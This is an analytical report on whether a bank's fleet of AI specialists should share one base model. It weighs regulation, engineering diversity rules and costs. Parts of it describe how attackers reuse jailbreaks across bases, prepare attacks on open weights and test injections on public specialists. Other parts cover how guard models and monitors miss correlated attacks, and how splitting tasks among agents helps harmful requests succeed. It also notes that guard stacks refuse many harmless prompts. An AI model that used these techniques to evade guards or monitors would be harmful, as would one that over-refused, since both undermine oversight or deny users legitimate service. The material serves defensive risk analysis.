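On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps that idea almost unchanged, and it applies closely to one base model shared by 20 specialists. But a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) because both are new and changing fast. The guidance therefore covers the bank's old statistical credit score but not its language models. It's less clear how the agencies would treat a specialist that outputs only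 a risk score, since the guidance includes AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

The guidance is only advice, even for the models it covers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says supervisors won't criticize a bank simply for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

In November, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework that helps its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", the federal government's new term. The OCC (2026) suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. The framework is weaker than the April guidance on shared dependence, because the OCC says it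 does not require adding up AI risk across a bank.

Other parts of the framework are more relevant to a shared base model. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider interdependencies when it classifies a use of AI and may include concentrations in its internal reports. For its more consequential uses, it may also test how it would contain a failure and continue by other means.

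Examiners may also look at the companies behind a bank's direct suppliers. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes the problem of "nested" AI, in which a vendor builds its product on another company's model. If a bank bought a mortgage assistant from one vendor and a complaints assistant from another, both could run on the same third company's model, perhaps without the bank knowing. The bank would remain accountable for both products.

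The framework creates no new requirements, but examiners already ask about these issues. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026) cites unnamed sources who said examiners had asked banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, and had asked about subcontractors and plans for failures. By October, examiners were also asking about Chinese-developed models and how a bank would shut down an autonomous system, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank that can't list which specialists run on which base would have trouble answering these questions.

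### Guidance and law for UK and EU banks

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles for managing model risk in *SS1/23* (2023). They apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. They came into force on May 17, 2024, as Deloitte's *From Principle to Practice* notes. The principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

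Unlike the US agencies, the PRA did not exclude generative AI, and its definition of a model is broad enough to include systems whose inputs and outputs aren't numbers. It expects banks to keep an inventory that helps them understand how their models depend on one another. For a LoRA fleet, that means recording the exact base version under each adapter, though the PRA does not ask for those versions to differ.

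The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a binding law on technology suppliers that has applied since January 17, 2025. Before a financial firm signs a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function, Article 29 requires it to consider concentration, including whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same supplier elsewhere. The firm must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, including other suppliers. Article 28 requires exit plans for such services, while Article 6 makes using several vendors optional.

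DORA looks at suppliers, so its idea of concentration can differ a lot from a shared base:

| Arrangement | Suppliers | Bases |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models from one hosting company | 1 | 2 |
| The same open model at two hosting companies | 2 | 1 |
| One downloaded open model on the bank's own machines | Possibly none for the model itself | 1 |

The second arrangement would protect the bank if one host went bankrupt, but a jailbreak or backdoor would affect both copies. In the third arrangement, the bank may receive no ongoing service from the model's developer, so Article 29 may not apply to the model. Article 8 would still apply because it requires firms to map their important technology assets and the links between them. A bank could therefore comply with DORA while running every specialist on one base, provided it has assessed that dependence and prepared for a failure.

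### Dependence of many banks on a few models

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities internationally, is concerned about the same problem on a larger scale. If many banks rely on the same model, a fault in it could affect much of the financial system at once. The FSB (2025) warned that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models, and that this dependence becomes a vulnerability when there are few alternatives.

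Authorities can't yet measure this dependence well. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of FSB members, which received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents asked firms about their use of outside AI models, but only a few asked how critical those models were. Few collected data on whether AI was making firms' market behavior more alike. The FSB proposed indicators of how critical, concentrated and replaceable AI suppliers are, and left it to national authorities to use them.

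The FSB's warnings became more urgent in 2026. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, called for resilience among critical outside suppliers in an August letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors (FSB, 2026). *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* (Seers, 2026) reports his warning that dependence on a handful of technology providers could undermine confidence across the system. Bailey's most immediate concern, though, was AI-assisted cyberattacks.

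The FSB also published guidance for individual firms. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* describes the June draft as 12 nonbinding practices and advises firms to keep a central inventory of their AI and strengthen their management of outside suppliers. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final version, published in October, put more emphasis on human oversight of AI agents. It dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents don't reason like people.

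A second base at each bank wouldn't necessarily make the whole system safer. Suppose 100 equally large banks each use one of five popular bases, with 20 banks on each base. A fault in one base then affects all the specialists at 20 banks. If every bank instead splits its specialists equally between two of the five bases, with the banks still spread evenly, the same fault affects half the specialists at 40 banks. The total number of affected specialists is the same. The second arrangement is better if a bank can manage with half its specialists, and worse if losing half would stop it working.

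### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

Medical regulation covers changes to a base model more directly. In the United States, a significant change to an authorised device may require the manufacturer to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

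In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The assessment must also cover how the changes affect one another. Once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan and the changes pass the plan's tests.

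Suppose a manufacturer sells four devices, each with its own adapter on the same base model, and one drafts X-ray reports while another summarises heart recordings. The FDA authorises devices, so the base has no approval of its own that could cover all four. A security fix to the base would need evidence for each device, and one device's plan might allow it while another's might not. The manufacturer could reuse general tests of the base in all four files, but good results on X-ray reports wouldn't show that the heart summaries are still accurate.

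The plans suit small, well-defined changes, such as retraining on more data of the same kind. Moving to the next generation of a base would be harder to include, because nobody can describe a model in detail before it exists. A manufacturer that uses a hosted base also has to make sure that the host can't change it without warning. The manufacturer could update one device without touching the others by using separate bases, or by keeping the old version of a shared base for the devices that aren't ready, but the FDA doesn't require either approach.

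### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places some duties on the developer of a general-purpose model and others on firms that build or use systems for high-risk purposes. Training an adapter could in principle make the bank responsible for a modified general-purpose model. Under an indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

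An ordinary adapter is nowhere near that. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token:

- Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens: about 7 × 10²³ operations
- An adapter trained on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens, three times over: about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations

The adapter uses about a millionth as much computing as the base, or roughly 1/300,000 of the threshold. This is true whether the fleet shares one base or is split across two.

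The bank's use of the model matters much more. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. If the bank builds its own specialist to assess loan applicants' creditworthiness, it counts as both the system's provider and its user. As provider, it has to manage risks, document and test the system, and show that the system conforms to the Act. As user, it has to arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. The bank would normally have far lighter duties for a specialist that answers questions about lost cards, even on the same base.

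The Act doesn't require a second model for high-risk uses. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, which a provider can achieve through redundancy, such as backup plans. The Act's approach to updates resembles the FDA's. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the bank plans for base updates when it first assesses the loan specialist, it may avoid repeating the full assessment after each update.

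The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were originally due to start on August 2, 2026 too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the bank needs to check the amended law before relying on either start date.

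### Where engineers insist on differences

Engineering standards come closest to requiring separate bases, because engineers have long known that identical backups can fail together. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, directs designers to estimate the beta factor, which is the share of a component's dangerous failures that would also disable its backup. Designers can use a checklist that gives credit for measures such as physical separation and different technologies, and the result is typically between 0.5% and 10%.

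The bank couldn't use that checklist for its base models because the checklist covers random hardware failures, and a flaw in a model's weights is a design fault that every copy has from the start. For design faults, the standard relies mainly on careful development, and it lists diverse programs as an optional technique for the more demanding safety functions.

US nuclear regulation goes further. Since 1993, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has expected designers of digital protection systems to assume that a software fault disables every identical copy at once. If that would disable a safety function, they need a different means of performing that function, or a different function that gives enough protection. Since 2023, the NRC has also accepted other ways of dealing with the risk if the designer can justify them.

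NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 report that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory prepared for the NRC, explains how to carry out the analysis. The designer divides the system into blocks, chosen so that a fault inside one shouldn't spread to others. Next, the designer assumes that all blocks of the same kind fail together, and checks for each possible accident whether the remaining blocks can still keep the plant safe. The report distinguishes six kinds of diversity, which have rough equivalents at the bank:

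| Kind of diversity | In a reactor | For a check on a loan specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analog and digital circuits | A language model and a program with fixed rules |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers | Bases from different developers |
| Functional | Control rods and injected boron | A judgment about the loan and a fixed limit on its size |
| Human | Different design teams | Different people writing the training examples |
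| Signal | Pressure and neutron measurements | The applicant's letter and the bank's own account records |
| Software | Different programs | Different model weights |

A second base model provides equipment and software diversity. It doesn't help if both specialists read the same forged letter, because nothing in either model's weights can show that the applicant invented the income. Checking the letter against the bank's account records might catch the forgery, even if the check ran on the first base model.

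The NRC also has a binding rule that names diverse equipment. Under 10 CFR 50.62, pressurized-water reactors must have equipment that starts the backup water supply and stops the turbine if the normal shutdown system fails, and that equipment must be diverse from the shutdown system. **No comparable rule requires a bank to check one model with a different one.**

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a different reason for variety in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under the heterogeneity control (SC-29), an organisation uses varied technologies so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the rest. This reason applies even if the components do different jobs, so it fits the bank's fleet better than the nuclear rule does. But NIST left the control out of its standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so federal agencies adopt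 it only if they decide they need it. NIST also warns that variety adds complexity, which can lead to configuration mistakes.

### When specialists with different jobs fall outside this reasoning

The nuclear rule makes sense because the backup can do the failed system's job, but the bank's mortgage specialist can't take over card disputes. If a fault in their shared base disables both, moving mortgages to another base would keep the mortgage service running but wouldn't help customers with disputed payments. Having fewer services fail at once may be a good business reason for a second base, but it doesn't provide the backup that the nuclear rule is about.

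Some parts of the fleet do back each other up. The second loan specialist is there to catch the first one's mistakes. A guard model has the same role, so the nuclear analysis would raise a question about a guard that is an adapter on the base it guards. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students who wrote programs separately still made many of the same mistakes, so the bank would also have to measure whether using a different base improves the check.

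Specialists with different jobs can also depend on the same backup, such as the staff who take over when one fails. Testing each specialist's fallback separately would not show whether there are enough staff to replace all 20 at once. To find out, the bank would have to run the exercise that NUREG/CR-6303 recommends, assuming that the whole base has failed, and count the people it would need immediately.

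IEC 61508 has another rule, which applies even to systems without redundancy. When one component serves several safety functions, designers must hold it to the standard of the most demanding one, unless they can show that the functions are sufficiently independent. The bank isn't bound by this rule, but it could sensibly test its shared base model to the standard its loan specialist needs, even though a lower standard would be enough for most of the fleet.

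## When separate bases are worth their cost, and the designs in between

A second base model is worth buying if it lowers the bank's expected losses by more than it adds to the bank's costs:

fall in expected yearly loss > added yearly cost of serving, evaluation, red-teaming and upkeep

Red-teaming means paying people to attack a model so that its owner can fix the weaknesses they find. Upkeep covers patches, updates and monitoring. The bank can get reasonable quotes for everything on the right side, but the left side is harder to estimate because it depends on how often specialists fail together and how much worse it is to lose 20 of them than to lose one.

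### Three shapes of loss

Let L(k) be the loss when k specialists fail together. The expected loss is the average of L(k), weighted by the probability of each k. The table uses the earlier case of 20 specialists that each fail on 5% of occasions. In the table, c is the loss from a single failure.

| How the loss grows | L(k) | Expected loss if failures are independent | Expected loss if all fail together |
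|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of failures | c × k | 1.0c | 1.0c |
| Steeply | c × k(k + 1)/2 | 1.5c | 10.5c |
| Not at all after the first failure | c for any k above 0 | 0.64c | 0.05c |

If 20 failures at once are exactly 20 times as bad as one, correlation alone makes no difference, and a second base helps only if it makes the specialists fail less often.

Losses rise steeply when repairs have to queue. Suppose all 20 specialists fail at once and one team repairs them one at a time, taking three days each. The first is out for three days, the second for six, and the last for 60. Adding these up gives the formula in the middle row. Twenty failures at different times cause a total loss of 20c, while a single failure of all 20 causes a loss of 210c, so separate bases help a great deal.

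The bottom row applies when one breach does all the damage, for example when any specialist could leak the same customer records. More bases then mean more distinct weaknesses, and the attacker needs only one. If each base independently has a 5% chance of a serious weakness in a given year, the chance that at least one base has such a weakness is 5% with a single base, 10% with two and 64% with 20.

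Schneider made this argument about computer networks in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He had warned in 2003 that it was dangerous for everyone to run the same software, and seven years later he listed three problems with that warning. Computers with the same software still differ in their settings and defenses, a second system requires money and expertise, and two varieties give much less protection than the hundreds found among South American potatoes. He added that attackers can break into a mixed network through any of its parts.

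That last point holds only if the parts give access to the same things. If only the bank's internal specialists can open customer records, a weakness in the public specialists' base doesn't expose those records.

The security of the second base matters too. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) concludes that diversity doesn't always make a network safer, largely because the effect depends on how secure each version of the software is. Language models also differ a lot in security. Chang and colleagues found that the data recipe explained about half of the variation in how often their models broke, and the particular pretraining run about a third, though both estimates have wide margins of error. A bank that adds a weaker base for the sake of diversity could suffer more successful attacks than before.

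### How an attacker changes the calculation

An ordinary fault strikes whichever inputs happen to arrive. An attacker looks for the weakness that pays best and then reuses it. Suppose it takes S hours to find a jailbreak on one base, and the jailbreak works on any other base with probability t. Breaking all m bases then takes, on average, at most

S × [1 + (m − 1)(1 − t)]

The attacker could need less work than that, because a jailbreak found on the second base may also work on the third. If t is 0.6, roughly the carry-over between different bases in the experiment on 150 models, attacking two bases takes 1.4 times as much work as attacking one, and attacking 20 takes up to 8.6 times as much.

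An open base lowers S because the attacker can prepare jailbreaks on it offline, as Tan and colleagues did, without the bank seeing. The bank can patch its own copy, but the attacker can keep practicing on the old one. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), said in the December talk *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. That figure is for the models themselves, not for private specialists built on them and protected by filters, so the bank's position is probably somewhat better.

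Attackers can also use the most exposed specialist to test attacks meant for the others. Anyone can try thousands of prompts on the card-dispute specialist, then put only the best one in a complaint letter that an internal specialist will read. If the two specialists run on different bases, these tests are a less reliable guide to what will work on the internal one, though still useful to the attacker.

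An attacker can reuse the idea behind a jailbreak even when the exact wording no longer works. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that recorded why each attack on two coding agents succeeded and which condition made it possible. On new tasks, with one attempt each, attacks based on these explanations worked 47% of the time, compared with 33% for the best rival method. Some weaknesses recurred in both agents and across the three models tested. Carry-over rates for fixed prompts therefore understate what a thoughtful attacker can reuse. Defenders can use the explanations too. In one set of tests, removing the enabling conditions cut attack success by 41 percentage points.

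But each added base needs its own red-teaming. Chang and colleagues say that even a new pretraining run on the same data may need it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how much red-teaming can achieve by comparing two leading systems released six months apart. Expert attackers needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests on the earlier system, and more than 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes differences like this mostly to the effort companies put into their defenses, and found almost no link between a model's ability and its resistance to jailbreaks.

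A bank can't match those companies' budgets, and the test covered biological misuse, which developers defend unusually well. By Davies's figures, other harmful requests took about 10 minutes, while biological ones took 5 hours. But the 40-fold gain from better defenses is larger than the 8.6-fold gain from 20 bases. If adding a second base halves the red-teaming each one gets, it may help the attacker.

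*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concluded that, once attackers' reactions are taken into account, a sensible defense is to keep a single system and use software to make each copy slightly different, which is called automated diversity. Tan and colleagues tested a low-overhead version of this idea, a secret rearrangement of a base's weights, though they did not test it with LoRA.

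### The bank's costs and losses

The next table compares one base, two bases (one for the 8 public specialists and one for the 12 internal ones) and 20. The GPU counts are those for a quiet day with one spare per base, at $40,000 per GPU. All the other prices and probabilities are invented:

- Evaluation and approval take $48,000 of staff time per base.
- Red-teaming and patching cost $60,000 per base.
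- Each base has a 5% chance per year of a fault so serious that the bank must withdraw it. One team then moves the specialists to another base at three days each, and every day without a specialist costs $10,000.
- Attackers find two serious jailbreaks a year on public specialists, and each specialist they break costs $10,000. The numbers of specialists reached are the earlier estimates of 15.3, 13.3 and 12.2.
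- Each base has a 1% chance per year of a weakness that leaks the customer records, at a cost of $5 million, and every base can reach them.

| Thousands of dollars per year | One base | Two bases | 20 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 120 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Evaluation and approval | 48 | 96 | 960 |
| Red-teaming and patching | 60 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Expected loss from withdrawn bases | 315 | 171 | 30 |
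| Expected loss from jailbreaks | 306 | 266 | 244 |
| Expected loss from leaked records | 50 | 100 | 910 |
| **Total** | **899** | **913** | **4,944** |

Twenty bases would add about $3.5 million to this fleet's costs. That is more than five times the total expected loss with one base, so they wouldn't pay for themselves even if they prevented every failure.

The second base costs $148,000 and lowers expected losses by $134,000. Because these numbers are invented, the $14,000 gap is too small to favor either option. The second base would break even if the yearly chance of having to withdraw a base were 5.5% instead of 5%, or about one withdrawal every 18 years instead of every 20. At 5%, it would break even if losing all 20 specialists at once cost $6.9 million instead of $6.3 million.

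Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Changed assumption | Net yearly benefit of a second base |
|---|---|
| None | −$14,000 |
| A base has a 10% chance of withdrawal | +$130,000 |
| Half of the faults that force a withdrawal affect both bases | −$86,000 |
| Withdrawal of all 20 costs the same, but smaller failures cost a proportional share | −$158,000 |
| No jailbreak carries over to the other base | +$127,000 |
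| Only the internal specialists can reach customer records | +$36,000 |
| Red-teaming costs $200,000 per base | −$154,000 |

How losses grow with the number of specialists out of service at once makes the largest difference. If they grow only in proportion, the second base no longer saves money on withdrawals, which was its main benefit. The bank should find out what it would cost to lose eight, 12 and 20 specialists before it gathers better data on jailbreaks. It could do this cheaply by asking each department how long it could manage by hand.

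### Five designs in between

The bank has other ways to limit the same losses:

| Design | Failure it contains | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A separate base for public or high-harm specialists only | Backdoors, bad updates and tailored jailbreaks in the other group's base | General jailbreaks, hard inputs and faults in shared software |
| A standby on another developer's model | An outage or retirement of the main base | Bad answers that nobody notices, and outages that hit both suppliers |
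| A guard model from another lineage | Harmful requests and actions that the guard recognises | Those that fool both models |
| Separate copies of one base | Crashes, overload and text leaking between groups | Every flaw in the weights |
| Tighter limits on each specialist's data and tools | Damage beyond what a fooled specialist can reach | Wrong answers, and misuse of the access that remains |

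A separate base costs about the same whether it runs two specialists or twelve, so the bank should choose which specialists to move based on how much harm each could do. If three specialists can transfer money or change account details, the bank could put just those three on the second base. This would help only slightly against jailbreaks that attackers have practiced on a public specialist, but it would probably help more against a backdoor or a bad update in the public base.

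Separate copies of one base cost less than every other option on the list except some access limits. At the example's prices, they add $40,000 for one spare GPU, and they need no new red-teaming because the weights are the same.

### How independent a guard from another lineage is

The best recent evidence suggests that a guard on a different base catches some of the attacks that fool the specialist's base, but fewer than one would expect if the two models were unrelated.

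Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that review an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they happen. Four AI judges and a set of 174 fixed rules each reviewed 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these dangerous actions. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, yet only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

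Yang turns such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(share that every layer misses) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two judges score ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3, while two independent judges would score 2. When Yang counted referrals to a person as misses, all pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.4, and the rules plus one judge scored between 1.9 and 2.1. Judges from different companies did no better than judges from the same company once Yang excluded a judge with poor records of how its answers were collected.

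*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar result for larger panels. The errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Dividing 10 by 1 + 9 × 0.21, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance, gives the same figure. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that harder questions explained little of the trend.

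**The bank would probably gain more independence by adding fixed rules to one guard model than by adding a second guard from another company.** A rule that blocks any payment above a limit works however persuasive the letter is. But rules cover only the cases their writers thought of. In Yang's tests, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for, mostly cloud computing. Nobody in those tests adapted their attacks to the checks, so a determined attacker would do better against both rules and guard models.

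In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna, an older model that is easy to break, against attackers who adapt. An 8-billion-parameter guard cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort, got past the same guard 19% of the time. The full stack let through more attacks than separate tests of its parts had predicted, and it wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts instead of the predicted 60%. The bank therefore has to test its guard and its specialists together.

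Published scores for guards can be misleading. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guards and reported a gap of 57 percentage points between results on public benchmarks and on new prompts. Some attacks made two of the guards write harmful text instead of classifying it. If a guard's output goes only to a program that accepts "safe" or "unsafe", that text never reaches a customer.

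A guard needs evaluation and red-teaming like any other model, so with one GPU it costs about $148,000 in the example, the same as a second base. If it stopped half of the jailbreak losses, it would save $153,000, while the second base saves $40,000 on jailbreaks. The estimate assumes that the guard refers few cases to people, since a referral protects the bank only if someone reviews it. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether such referrals counted as caught.

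### Standby models in production

Outages of single suppliers are common enough to plan for. Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026) describes a global disruption on June 2 that halted work at firms that relied on Anthropic's Claude. Thoughtworks recommends simple substitutes, such as keyword search when AI search fails, and says automatic switching between several models is worth considering but could cause problems.

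Models from different suppliers can fail at the same time. On September 3, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had disruptions that began within about 80 minutes of each other and lasted two to three hours, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. SpaceX reported an outage at its Memphis data center, which runs xAI's Grok, and apologised to other companies that use its computers. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX. Some observers suggested that users of Grok and Claude then overloaded OpenAI, but this was unconfirmed. A bank that wants an independent standby should check where each model runs as well as who made it. If the bank runs its main base on its own machines, a hosted standby already runs on separate ones.

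Switching can also lose the conversation. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 failures in which a second provider took over. The new model remembered an earlier fact 99.2% of the time when it received the whole conversation, but almost never when it received only the latest message. The comparison favors Pandey and Singh's method because they built the baseline to discard the history, and both work for a company that sells such a system. Their finding about overload is more useful. Programs that retried at fixed intervals flooded the standby with requests until it locked them out. Waiting longer after each failed attempt, with some randomness in the delay, solved the problem.

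The bank's adapters won't work on the standby, so the bank must either train a second set or write prompts for a general model. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes choosing the substitute separately for each use. The bank would pick the model from a different provider that scores next best on the skill the job needs, and treat the drop in score as the performance lost by switching. It would also need to complete an operational, security, legal and risk review before using any substitute.

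A standby reduces the steep part of the loss because it can take over all 20 specialists' work while the repair team works through the queue. If it did half of that work adequately, it would halve the $315,000 expected loss from withdrawals, saving about $158,000. Evaluation and red-teaming would cost $108,000, plus the time to write and test 20 prompts. A permanent second base saves $144,000 on the same failures and costs $148,000. The standby does not protect against a backdoor or jailbreak that no one has noticed, because nothing triggers the switch.

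### Limits on data and tools

Access limits reduce the damage when a specialist fails, while every other design tries to prevent the failure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that models may never reliably separate instructions from the text they read, and he recommends ordinary program rules that restrict what the system can do. One simple rule is that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. A specialist that reads a customer's complaint could then open that customer's account but nobody else's, whatever instructions the complaint contains.

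In the example, limits that halved the damage from each broken specialist would save $153,000 a year with one base, more than the second base saves in total. The limits work with any base. They also determine whether a second base adds a new way to reach the customer records, so the bank should set them first and then redo the calculation.

Dividing one task among specialists with narrow roles can make a harmful request more likely to succeed. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave GPT-4o 100 harmful tasks to carry out in a web browser. A single agent with all the tools completed 10% of them. When a coordinator divided the work among two to four specialists with different tools, the team completed 27% to 38%. Each specialist saw only a harmless-looking step, and the coordinator refused fewer tasks than the single agent had. The effect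 was much smaller in tests on a desktop computer, and no design was safest in every setting. A bank that splits a job this way should check the whole request before dividing it.

### Conditions for each choice

One shared base suits a fleet in which most specialists are idle most of the time, staff or a standby can take over if every specialist stops at once, and one security team does all the testing. It also suits a fleet in which any specialist could cause the worst loss, because more bases would give attackers more ways in. A bank with that kind of fleet, if it is under heavy attack, does better to spend its red-teaming budget on one base and add access limits, fixed rules and a guard. A regulated bank can also share a base, provided it records its dependence on that base and has tested a way to continue without it.

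Partial separation, usually with two bases, makes sense when the following are true:

- Losing the whole fleet would cost far more than losing its parts one at a time. In the example, the threshold is about $7 million at a 5% yearly chance.
- A few specialists could do most of the harm, and strangers can practice on the others.
- Access limits already keep the public specialists away from the most valuable data.
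- The bank can red-team both bases as thoroughly as it would have tested one.

A regulated firm has another reason to use separate bases if one specialist checks another's decisions, or if some specialists must go through a slow approval process for every update while others need fast patches. In the second case, two versions of the same base may be enough.

Full separation is realistic for a handful of busy, critical specialists. Three specialists that each fill their own GPUs would need two more bases, which would cost about $300,000 a year in evaluation, red-teaming and spare GPUs. Assuming the same 5% chance of withdrawal and the same repair queue, the extra bases are worth the money if losing one specialist until it is repaired would cost at least about $2 million. Payment screening at a large bank might reach that level, but a specialist that answers questions about opening hours would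 not. In a heavily attacked setting, each of the three also needs its own red team and its own data, because three weakly defended bases with access to the same records would be easier to steal from than one strong base.
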